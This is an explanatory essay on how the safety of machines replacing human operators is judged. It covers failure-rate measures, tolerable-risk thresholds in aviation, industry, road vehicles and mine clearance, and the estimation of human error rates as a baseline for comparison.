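# When a Machine Is Safe Enough to Replace a Human Operator

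## What has to be decided when a machine takes over a job

Machines are taking over jobs in which a mistake, or the work itself, can injure someone, such as driving, clearing mines, handling radioactive waste, watching industrial alarms and reading medical scans. Machines make errors in all of these jobs, as do the people who do them now. Someone, such as a regulator, a hospital or a plant manager, therefore has to decide how much error to accept and what evidence to ask for. The methods for deciding come from safety engineering, statistics and research on how people work with machines.

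Suppose an operator in the control room of a chemical plant misses one alarm in every 1,000. The plant's owner tests a machine on 1,000 alarms, and it misses none. Should the machine take over?

Deciding whether a machine can replace a human operator involves three separate questions. The first is how often the plant can tolerate a missed alarm. Testing can't answer this, because it depends on what a miss leads to. One miss in 1,000 may be far too many if a miss can release chlorine, but acceptable if it spoils a batch of paint. The second is how often the machine misses alarms over the long run. This depends on both the machine and the plant, and observing 1,000 alarms gives only a rough estimate. The third is how sure the owner must be of the long-run rate before acting on it, which depends on the consequences of being wrong and how easy it is to switch back to a human operator.

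Engineers have separate names for the first two questions. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, "risk analysis" means estimating a risk and "risk evaluation" means judging whether it exceeds the tolerable level. In the guide, that level depends on society's current values, cost and what is achievable, so measurement alone cannot determine it. Regulators of driverless vehicles have mostly set it by comparison with human drivers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The first global rules for fully driverless systems, adopted in June 2026, call for performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for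 driverless vehicles* (2026).

### The work at issue

Driving is the job that most people can see machines taking over. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

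Mine clearance is at a much earlier stage. The Straits Times' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* describes how the HALO Trust, a demining charity, uses AI to find explosives in drone photographs with around 70 per cent accuracy. At a site north of Kyiv, an operator sits in a steel cage and steers an unmanned excavator by joystick, while people still search the nearby woods by hand. One of them, Olha Kava, said that of course there is fear, and that it motivates her to do the job properly.

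*Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) describes robot arms being tested for handling nuclear waste at Sellafield in England. The arms reach into gloveboxes, sealed cabinets where workers otherwise sort radioactive material through thick gloves that a sharp object can pierce.

Responding to alarms was the first of these jobs that machines took over. Process plants and railways have long relied on systems that detect a dangerous condition and respond automatically, for instance by shutting a valve. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety* that these systems ran on simple relays until the 1980s, and that many engineers then resisted programmable controllers because a software fault can lie hidden for years until a particular operating condition triggers it.

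The American Medical Association maintains the codes that American doctors use to describe their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, now sorts AI software by how much of the interpreting it does. The top category covers software that reaches clinical conclusions with no physician involved at that moment.

Work with mines and gloveboxes endangers the worker, so using a machine protects someone even if the machine is no more accurate. A missed alarm or a misread scan mostly injures somebody other than the operator, so using a machine for those jobs has to be justified by its error rate or by sparing people work that wears them down.

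### Failure, hazard and harm

ISO/IEC defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and risk combines severity with the probability that the harm occurs. In the invented plant, the chlorine tank is a hazard, and a leak is a hazardous event. Whether the leak harms anyone depends on who is within reach of the gas and whether they can get away.

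The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Some residual risk always remains after every protective measure is in place, so no product is "safe" in the everyday sense of having no risk. The guide advises writers to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

"Failure" is harder to define. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as "loss of ability to perform as required". The European Commission's regulation uses a narrower definition, the end of an intended behaviour because of a hardware or software fault. It deals separately with a vehicle that has no fault but still overlooks a pedestrian in fog. For comparisons with people, it works better to count as a failure any occasion when the operator, human or machine, does not do what the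 job requires, since healthy eyes would not excuse a driver who hit a pedestrian.

Anyone who reports a failure rate also has to say which kind of failure it counts, because an overlooked mine can kill someone, while a false alarm wastes an hour of digging. HALO's 70 per cent could mean that the software overlooks three mines in ten, that it often marks harmless scrap as a mine, or some mixture of the two.

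Then there is the moment at which one counts. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin take issue with an informal figure of 95% for human performance, which they think probably comes from one-shot tests such as labelling images. People notice their slips and repair them. If a person gets a task wrong 5% of the time, and fails to put it right in 5% of those cases, the task ends badly only 0.25% of the time. So the same worker fails once in 20 tasks or once in 400, depending on whether one counts slips or outcomes. (The multiplication is a simplification, as they acknowledge. An operator who misread a screen once may well misread it again, which would make recovery less likely; several chances to recover would make it more likely.)

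Finally, every failure rate applies to an operating domain, the stated conditions in which the machine is meant to work. For a driverless vehicle, these can include places, times of day, weather and types of road. The domain matters because certain conditions can trigger a hidden software fault like the one Lundteigen describes. If rain triggers it, a machine can run for a year of dry days without failing and then fail on every rainy day.

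### Per hour, per mile, per demand

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, which here means the amount of work, in hours, miles or cases, over which someone counts the failures. ISO/IEC uses "exposure" differently, to mean people being within reach of a hazard. For equipment that mostly waits, engineers prefer the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the equipment fails when it has to act. Lundteigen explains that IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, applies this probability to a safety function that has to act less than once a year on average, and dangerous failures per hour to one that acts more often or continuously.

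The two measures cannot be compared directly, because a probability per demand has no unit of time. Multiplying it by the number of demands per hour or per year turns it into a rate. In Lundteigen's example, a safety function fails on 0.005 of demands and receives one demand a year. The dangerous event therefore gets past it 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years.

Take three invented machines, each with its failure rate quoted in the customary unit:

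| Machine | Rate as quoted | Conditions of use | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency valve | 1 in 100 demands | one demand every 10 years | 0.0000001 |
| Driving system | 1 crash in 1,000,000 miles | average speed 25 mph | 0.000025 |
| Alarm watcher | 1 in 1,000 alarms | 6 alarms an hour | 0.006 |

The valve fails about once in 1,000 years, while the alarm watcher misses something every 167 hours, or roughly once a week if it runs around the clock. The valve looks ten times worse only before the figures are converted to time between failures. Most of the difference in those times comes from the third column, which describes the workplace. In a plant that needs it every week, the same valve would fail about once every two years.

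Even converted rates don't measure severity, since a crash and a missed alarm have different consequences. The choice of exposure measure alone can also change a comparison. Hubbard reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, so dividing crashes by only the miles driven with a passenger would almost double the rate per mile. An empty car has no passenger to injure but can still hit a cyclist, so the right divisor depends on whose harm is being measured.

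### What a count can tell

Suppose a glovebox robot drops an item once per 1,000 hours of work, on average over the long run. The expected number of drops in 5,000 hours is five, but the actual number will vary by luck. If drops happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* drops when *m* are expected is then *m*^*k* × *e*^(−*m*) / *k*!, where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. For *m* = 5, the count is from two to nine about 93% of the time, so one laboratory could see two drops while another with an identical robot sees nine.

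In practice, the count is known and the rate is not. An upper confidence bound limits how high the rate could plausibly be, given the count. Say the robot drops five items in 5,000 hours. If its true rate were 2.1 drops per 1,000 hours, the expected count would be about 10.5, and a count of five or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. At any higher rate, it would be even less likely. So 2.1 per 1,000 hours is the 95% upper confidence bound, about twice the observed rate. More data at the same observed rate would lower the bound. With 50 drops in 50,000 hours, it would be about 1.3 per 1,000 hours.

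The 95% describes the method, which, when used on many machines, will set the bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular robot has a 95% chance of being better than its bound, because that chance also depends on what was known about the robot beforehand. The 95% level is a convention, and an owner with more to lose can ask for 99%.

For alarms, where each case is a hit or a miss, the exact formula is slightly different, but the Poisson distribution is a very close approximation when misses are rare. Even a count of zero has an upper bound above zero. These bounds account only for chance variation in the count. If a software update changes the robot halfway through the count, or the robot moves to dirtier gloveboxes, the bound describes conditions that no longer hold. Lundteigen gives a related warning about the calculated failure figures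 for safety systems, which leave out some types of failure and depend on assumptions about how well tests and diagnostics work.

### Assisting, supervised and unsupervised machines

An assisting machine supplies information or does part of a job, and a person does the rest. A supervised machine does the task while a person watches and can step in. An unsupervised machine works with nobody able to correct it in time. For a supervised machine, the failure rate that matters is that of the machine and the watcher together, which depends on how well the person watches.

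Official labels do not exactly match these plain terms. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), uses "assistance" for systems that steer and control a car's speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. Only an automated driving system, which can manage every situation reasonably expected in its operating domain, may let the driver disengage. The AMA uses "autonomous" much more loosely. Its first autonomous level covers software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment for a physician to accept or reject. At the second level, the software goes ahead unless someone stops it. At the third, it starts treatment by itself and physicians review the treatment's progress.

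SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the best-known scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Each level describes the roles that the design assigns to the human and the machine, even if they don't perform them. For example, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. A Level 4 car is therefore not necessarily safer than a Level 2 car, and comparing their safety requires measuring how often each fails.

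### Trust and trustworthiness

UNECE warns that the better an assistance system works, the more its driver will tend to trust it and the less closely the driver will watch. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026) quotes a definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty. Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the machine, and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) lists competence and reliability among its components.

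People can trust a machine too much or too little. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) calls blind acceptance overtrust and blanket rejection undertrust. It uses the researchers Lee and See's term "calibrated trust" for confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do. Overtrust leads to automation bias, in which people check a machine's output too little. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook an event because the machine did not flag it. A control-room operator who relies on an alarm filter could make both mistakes. Undertrust also does harm when people refuse a machine that would have spared them injuries.

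*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds the condition that trust counts as calibrated only when the machine's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts every machine will be right about the good ones, but only by luck. Researchers typically test for calibration by making a system more or less trustworthy and recording how much people then rely on it. For such an experiment, they need to know beforehand how good the system is. A survey in which passengers say they feel safe in a robotaxi does not show how safe it is, so it cannot replace a crash rate.

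## How a tolerable risk becomes a required failure rate

A regulator can set an absolute threshold for the tolerable failure rate instead of basing it on the failure rate of the people who do the job now. The same threshold then applies no matter who or what does the job.

An absolute threshold often starts as a tolerable risk of death for one person, which engineers then have to convert into a failure rate for a piece of equipment. Suppose the owner of the invented chemical plant decides that a given worker's risk of being killed by a chlorine leak may be at most one in a million per year. Pressure in the tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and an automatic valve relieves it. If the valve fails, chlorine escapes. The worker is within reach of the gas 10% of the time, and half of the people within reach die. Without the valve, the worker's risk would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.005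 per year. To reduce that to 0.000001, the valve must fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed.

The one-in-a-million figure is the only input that is a judgement about what is tolerable. The other inputs describe the plant, and the owner can change some of them. If workers spent half as much time near the tank, a valve that fails twice as often would be good enough.

### One in a billion flight hours

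The best-known absolute threshold comes from aviation. A failure condition is a state of the aeroplane caused by one or more failures. It counts as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Each catastrophic condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, traces the number to British regulators who were certifying Concorde. They reasoned as follows:

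1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems, as opposed to, say, its crew or the weather. That is 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. The systems of a new aircraft should do no worse, so all its catastrophic failure conditions together may have a rate of 10⁻⁷.
4. An aircraft has at most about 100 such conditions. An equal share for each is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100, or 10⁻⁹.

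The last step, dividing the total of 10⁻⁷ into fixed shares, was a convenience. Checking an aircraft against the total requires an analysis of every system on it, but with a fixed share the designers of the brakes can work without waiting for the designers of the rudder. EASA, the European regulator, acknowledges in its guidance, *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, that the figure of 100 was "assumed, arbitrarily".

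The starting point is also open to dispute. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, in the trade magazine Vertical, puts the accident rate in the 1970s at about four per million hours. On that account, systems caused four accidents per ten million hours, so the target of one required a fourfold improvement rather than matching the existing rate.

A different argument leads to the same number. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, imagines a type of airliner with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If there are 100 kinds of potentially catastrophic failure and none should be expected in the life of the fleet, each can occur at a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even this leaves no margin, since 100 kinds of failure at that rate add up to one expected catastrophe over the fleet's life.

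Many aircraft types now have far larger fleets. If 5,000 aircraft each fly as many hours as one of Rushby's 100, they accumulate about 500 million hours, and a single failure condition with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has a 39% chance of occurring at least once.

American law states the requirement in words. Under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), each catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". A condition is extremely improbable if it is not expected to occur during the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of the type. For a large fleet, this definition is stricter than the numerical limit. The European text has the same two requirements.

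The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour appears only in the FAA's guidance, for manufacturers who support their case with calculations. The FAA accepts rates up to three times that as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. It also warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and that the values in the guidance are not its goals for accident rates. Less severe conditions may occur more often, up to 10⁻⁷ per hour for a "hazardous" condition, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ per hour for a "major" one, which might significantly add to the crew's workload.

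The ban on single failures guards against mistakes in the probability calculations. With few exceptions, a manufacturer may not let the failure of one part bring down the aeroplane, however reliable it argues the part is. There must be a backup, and it must be in working order. So when a catastrophe takes two failures and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the rule also caps the probability of the hidden failure. The total probability of all the hidden failures that could combine with a given visible one may not exceed one in 1,000.

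The FAA sometimes requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability calculation. It does this for certain emergency evacuation equipment because evacuations vary too much for anyone to define the scenarios.

### Safety integrity levels

Outside aviation, engineers commonly use the safety integrity levels (SILs) of the IEC 61508 standard. Each level is a band of permitted failure rates. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the bands:

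| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The chlorine valve has to act only once in ten years, so the middle column applies. It can fail no more than once in 5,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. If the owner tolerated ten times the risk to the worker, the limit would be one failure in 500 demands, which requires SIL 2.

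The bands are a scale rather than estimates, and each spans a factor of ten. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year. A function that has to act once a year and fails one time in 1,000 lets a dangerous event through once in 1,000 years, or about 10⁻⁷ times an hour, so it sits at the lower edge of SIL 2 in both columns. The level a given plant needs depends on the tolerable risk, which the scale does not provide.

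Experts disagree about what a band means for software. Manufacturers can count how often metal parts corrode or wear out. Because software does neither, Daniels and Tudor argue that applying the statistics for worn parts to programs gives overly optimistic results. Rushby answers that the conditions that trigger a software fault occur with some probability, so a failure rate for software makes sense, although very low rates are impractical to measure.

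In practice, a required failure rate for software tends to become a required amount of checking. Rushby counts the objectives in DO-178B, the aviation software guidelines then in force, and finds 57 for software whose failure would be major, 65 if it would be hazardous and 66 if it would be catastrophic. The corresponding failure rates are 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, so eight more objectives would have to make failure 100 times less likely, and one more after that another 100 times. Rushby finds no clear link between the number of objectives and the failure rate. A label such as "SIL 3" on a program is therefore weaker evidence of its failure rate than the same label on a valve with a long service record.

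### Limits on the risk to one person

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published figures for how much risk a person may have to bear. They appeared in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), and HSE applied them to industry generally in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

The limit for a worker is a one in 1,000 chance of dying from the job in a year. HSE chose it because it was about the most that any sizeable group of British workers ordinarily accepted. The limit for a member of the public living near a plant is one in 10,000, because the plant imposes the risk on people who do not work there. HSE regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable for anyone. It argues that people already face about a one in 100 chance of dying each year, averaged over a lifetime, so an extra one in a million hardly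 changes it.

Most hazardous work falls between the upper and lower figures, where an employer must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

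A £50,000 shield that protects ten workers for 20 years and cuts each one's annual risk of death from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000 would prevent 0.016 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, that benefit is worth £32,000. The shield costs more than that, but not grossly more, so the employer should probably fit it. If the shield cost £1 million, the employer could probably refuse. HSE has no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so two inspectors could disagree about a price in between.

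Under ALARP, the required failure rate depends on which safety measures are available and what they cost. An employer whose workers sort nuclear waste by hand may be well within the limit today. If a robot arm that does the job from a safe distance becomes cheap, the same risk may no longer be as low as reasonably practicable.

Railways in continental Europe have used a different starting point, minimum endogenous mortality, described in an annex to the railway standard EN 50126 (1999). It begins with the age group least likely to die, children between 5 and 15, and takes their death rate as two in 10,000 per year. A new transport system should not noticeably raise even that rate. The annex assumes that a person is exposed to up to 20 technical systems, so each may add at most a twentieth of that rate, or one death per 100,000 people per year.

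To convert a tolerable annual risk into a failure rate, an engineer needs to know how long people are exposed. If a passenger's tolerable risk of death is 10⁻⁵ per year and they spend 500 hours a year on trains, their risk can be at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If one dangerous failure in ten would kill that passenger, the train can have at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which falls in SIL 2.

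Like aviation's 100 failure conditions, the figure of 20 systems makes it possible to divide a total risk into a limit for each one. The total is also out of date. In much of western Europe, fewer than one in 10,000 children of that age now die each year, so repeating the derivation today would make the limit at least twice as strict.

### An indicative number for driverless vehicles

Carmakers can use both ALARP and minimum endogenous mortality. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the grounds for accepting a risk under ISO 21448, a standard for vehicle functions that can cause harm without malfunctioning. Another is positive risk balance, under which a machine must cause less harm overall than the human work it replaces. All of these grounds need a benchmark, such as an accident record or the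 death rate of children. "Absolute" thresholds are therefore less detached from existing risks than the name suggests, because each comes from a comparison that was made once and then kept fixed.

In Annex II of its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for putting such a vehicle on the market. It derived the figure from current accident data for cars, buses, coaches and lorries in the European Union. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated parking but did not change Annex II.

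Road statistics usually count deaths per mile, so comparing them with an hourly rate requires an average speed. At 30 mph, a vehicle covers 300 million miles in ten million hours. One death in that distance is 0.33 per 100 million miles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, estimated 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, about three and a half times as high. The gap is smaller in countries with safer roads. Great Britain has roughly 1,600 road deaths a year over some 330 billion vehicle miles, which is about 0.5 per 100 million.

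The result changes with the assumed speed. A shuttle that averages 15 mph could cause 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles and still meet the criterion, while a lorry on a motorway at 60 mph could cause only 0.17. Over the same distance, an hourly limit is therefore stricter on the faster vehicle.

The criterion also counts only deaths. A vehicle that often broke cyclists' legs but never killed anyone would meet the criterion, although the regulation's general ban on unreasonable risk might still prohibit it. It is hard to tell from the text how injuries should be weighed against deaths. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the regulation defines "unreasonable risk" but neither "risk" nor "safety".

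### From 99.6% to all mines

Mine clearance went in the opposite direction, replacing a numerical standard with a procedure. In the 1990s, the United Nations' standard for humanitarian clearance required teams to remove 99.6% of mines, which allowed them to leave four in every 1,000.

The percentage did not set a fixed limit on the risk to people who would use the land, because a field that once held 250 mines could still contain one, while a field that once held 2,500 could still contain ten. It was also usually impossible to check, because there is seldom a reliable record of how many mines a field held. An inspector who finds a mine in a cleared field knows that the team missed it, but not what fraction of the mines the team missed.

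The *International Mine Action Standards*, which replaced earlier rules in 2001, require the removal or destruction of all mines and other explosive hazards in a specified area, down to a specified depth. They rely on accrediting clearance organisations, monitoring their work and inspecting the land afterwards, which can include searching samples of the ground again. The standards' test for whether land needs no further work is "all reasonable effort", which resembles ALARP.

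Instructing a clearance team to clear "all" mines does not guarantee that every released field is free of them. But a team that finds a missed mine must now explain it as a defect, whereas under the old figure it could have attributed the mine to the permitted 0.4%.

The change also affects how well a machine must perform. Software that overlooks some mines in drone photographs can still help a team choose where to search first, as long as the whole procedure clears the ground. If land were released based on the software's results alone, the farmer would be at risk from any mines it missed.

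### Who decides what is acceptable

All of these thresholds assume that someone can know how much risk is acceptable. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a way to find out. Starr argued that a society learns to balance an activity's risks and benefits by trial and error, so accident and economic statistics show what people accept. Starr plotted deaths per hour of exposure against the benefit in dollars for activities such as driving, flying, hunting and skiing. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. The risk they accepted also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

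HSE's limit for workers and aviation's starting rate are based on similar reasoning, in which a risk that people already live with is a guide to what they may be asked to accept.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested that inference in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, vaccinations and bicycles. The participants judged the current level of risk too high for most of the 30, and the risks they perceived bore little relation to the benefits they perceived. Their answers did not reflect the balance that Starr described society as having already struck.

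Starr's pattern reappeared in the levels of risk that participants said *would* be acceptable. These levels rose with benefit, but they also depended on the kind of risk, such as whether people choose it, whether it is familiar and whether they dread it. So the same death rate may be acceptable for skiing and unacceptable for a nuclear plant. The sample was small and far from typical of the American public, so its ratings are a poor basis for policy. But the objection to Starr doesn't depend on those ratings. People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative, and accident statistics can't distinguish that from consent.

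Some thresholds account for these differences. HSE's limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, and the FAA's limits tighten as the possible loss of life grows. The EU's 10⁻⁷ groups the passenger who ordered a driverless taxi with the pedestrian who had no say in whether it would be on the street. It also doesn't vary with the vehicle's purpose, even though, as Nolte and colleagues note, the public will accept some risks if it sees enough benefit.

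Defenders of numerical thresholds can grant most of this. They reply that anyone who lets a machine operate accepts some level of risk, whether or not it is written down, and that a written number gives critics something specific to dispute. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, the inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that the public could discuss them. HSE published its limits in 1988, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992.

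The reply is convincing only if the derivation is published along with the number. Readers who see only aviation's 10⁻⁹ don't know that it rests on an arbitrary assumption of 100 failure conditions, so they can't ask whether a modern airliner has 300.

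## Which human performance the machine must match

A regulator can require a machine to do at least as well as a human, instead of setting a tolerable failure rate. Someone then has to decide which people to measure and find out how often they fail at the job. A tired, hurried worker can make ten times as many mistakes as a rested one, so a machine may make fewer mistakes than the tired worker but more than the rested one.

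### Estimating how often people make mistakes

When people do a job often and someone records the results, engineers can calculate the error rate directly from the records. Many dangerous tasks are too rare for that. No plant, for example, has enough chlorine leaks to measure how often its operators mishandle them. For these tasks, engineers use human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating the probability that a person gets a given task wrong.

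One of the oldest methods, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), breaks a task into small actions and gives an error probability for each. *Human reliability analysis* (2011), a briefing note from the Energy Institute, a British professional body, quotes some of its figures. The probability of picking the wrong control from a group of similar ones, told apart only by their labels, is 0.003. The probability of failing to carry out a check correctly can be around 0.05.

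HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, treats the task as a whole. The analyst chooses the closest of nine general task types, each with a nominal error probability, and multiplies that probability by a factor for every condition that makes errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier *E*, and the analyst judges what share *p* of the full effect is present. The factor is (*E* − 1) × *p* + 1. If the result of multiplying the nominal probability by all the factors exceeds 1, the analyst sets it to 1.

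The Energy Institute applies HEART to a crane crew moving a container over a production area, where a dropped load could break pipework and release flammable gas. The closest HEART task type is moving a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking, which has a nominal error probability of 0.003. Extreme time pressure can multiply this probability by 11. The analysts thought the crew was under less than extreme pressure and chose a factor of 6, which corresponds to half the full effect. This gave an error probability of 0.018, or 18 errors in 1,000 lifts.

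The Energy Institute's example stops there. Suppose that the crane operator is also moderately stressed and has gone a night without sleep. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, recommend a maximum multiplier of 2 for stress and 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep. The calculation then continues as follows:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Share present | Factor | Error probability so far |
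|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal) | – | – | – | 0.003 |
| Time pressure | 11 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.018 |
| Stress | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.027 |
| One night without sleep | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.032 |

The estimate is now 32 errors in 1,000 lifts, about 11 times the nominal rate. Not every error would drop the load. The crew first raises the container half a metre to check that it hangs level, which should expose most mistakes with the slings.

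The evidence for the multipliers is uneven. Bell and Williams (the same Williams who devised HEART) went through some 25,000 papers, abstracts and web pages and found 180 papers with usable data on errors. They kept 32 of the 38 original multipliers, in some cases only because they found no contrary evidence. In the studies they cite, the effect of stress ranges from almost none to 2.2 times as many errors. Combining the multipliers by multiplication also assumes that the conditions act independently, but a sleepless night can make a person feel stressed.

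### How well the predictions matched real crews

An international project tested these methods at a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), a report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compares the performance of 14 licensed crews with the predictions of 13 teams of analysts. The staff who assessed the crews did not know the analysts' predictions.

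In one scenario, a tube ruptured in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it. All 14 crews managed this. In a harder version, some useful radiation readings had failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not succeed. One team of analysts had predicted a failure probability of 0.02 for the harder version. At that rate, the chance of seven or more failures among 14 crews would be about four in a billion. Another team predicted 0.025 for a task that every crew failed. Both teams had assumed that once a crew was following the right emergency procedure, it no longer had to work out what was wrong with the plant.

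The predictions also disagreed with one another. Even without the highest and lowest estimates, predictions for a single steam-generator task differed by up to a factor of about 100. In a second set of scenarios, where the steam generators lost their water supply, predictions differed by a factor of ten or slightly more. No method was consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The methods did better at ranking tasks, and as a group they correctly predicted more failures on the hardest ones. HEART's ranking was among the best in the tube-rupture scenarios but not in the others, and NRC rates its numerical predictions as fair overall. NRC also criticizes HEART for having no scale for judging how strongly a condition is present. In the crane example, an analyst who put time pressure at 20% of its full effect would use a factor of 3, while one who put it at 60% would use 7.

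The simulator could test only some of the predictions. When all 14 crews succeed at a task, the failure probability could plausibly be anything from about 0.0001 to 0.13, so almost any prediction for an easy task fits the results. The results for hard tasks are strong evidence against some of the predictions.

Human reliability analysis is therefore useful for finding out what makes a job error-prone, which is what the Energy Institute mainly recommends it for, but it is a poor source for a human baseline. If two competent analysts' estimates can differ by a factor of 100, beating one of them by a factor of three is weak evidence that a machine outperforms a human operator.

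### Counting errors on the railway

Counting real errors avoids this problem but requires a suitable measure of exposure. Train drivers sometimes fail to stop at a red signal, known in the industry as passing a signal at danger. RSSB's *2025*, an article from Britain's rail safety body, gives an annual total of 294 such errors. British trains run a little over 300 million miles a year, so drivers make this error about once per million miles.

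The number of red signals a driver passes per mile depends partly on how many the driver meets. Freight trains meet 2.3 times as many red signals per mile as passenger trains, and empty passenger trains over 4.5 times as many, according to RSSB's *Signals Passed at Danger*. A freight driver who is as reliable as a passenger driver at each red signal would therefore pass more than twice as many per mile and seem less reliable by that measure.

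The share of red signals that drivers pass has to be estimated. In seven British signalling areas, about 3.3% of approaches to signals were to a red one. If trains meet one signal per mile on average, which is a guess, drivers approach about ten million red signals a year and pass roughly one in 35,000. The true rate could easily be two or three times higher or lower, because red signals are much more common in some areas than in others.

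Even so, the rate is about 100 times lower than HEART's nominal figure for the crane job. Drivers practise this task every working day, and yellow signals and a warning in the cab usually prepare them for a red. RSSB reports that drivers are probably already at the limit of human performance. A machine would have to be much more reliable to match them than to match the crane crew.

### Why "94% of crashes are human error" misleads

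Supporters of driverless cars often argue from the causes of accidents rather than from error rates. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) attributed 94% of crashes to drivers, and others reinterpreted this to mean that human error causes 94% of serious accidents.

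The statistic comes from a survey of American crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators gave each crash one "critical reason", which was often the last failure before it. If a driver brakes too late for a junction hidden behind a bend, the critical reason is the late braking, although a better road layout could also have prevented the crash. NHTSA warned that the critical reason was not meant to indicate the cause of the crash or who was at fault.

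Xiao and colleagues object to the label "human error" more generally, because it draws attention away from the system in which people work. They note that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 made mistakes while reading unclear signals on a control panel. Another operator might well have made the same mistakes there.

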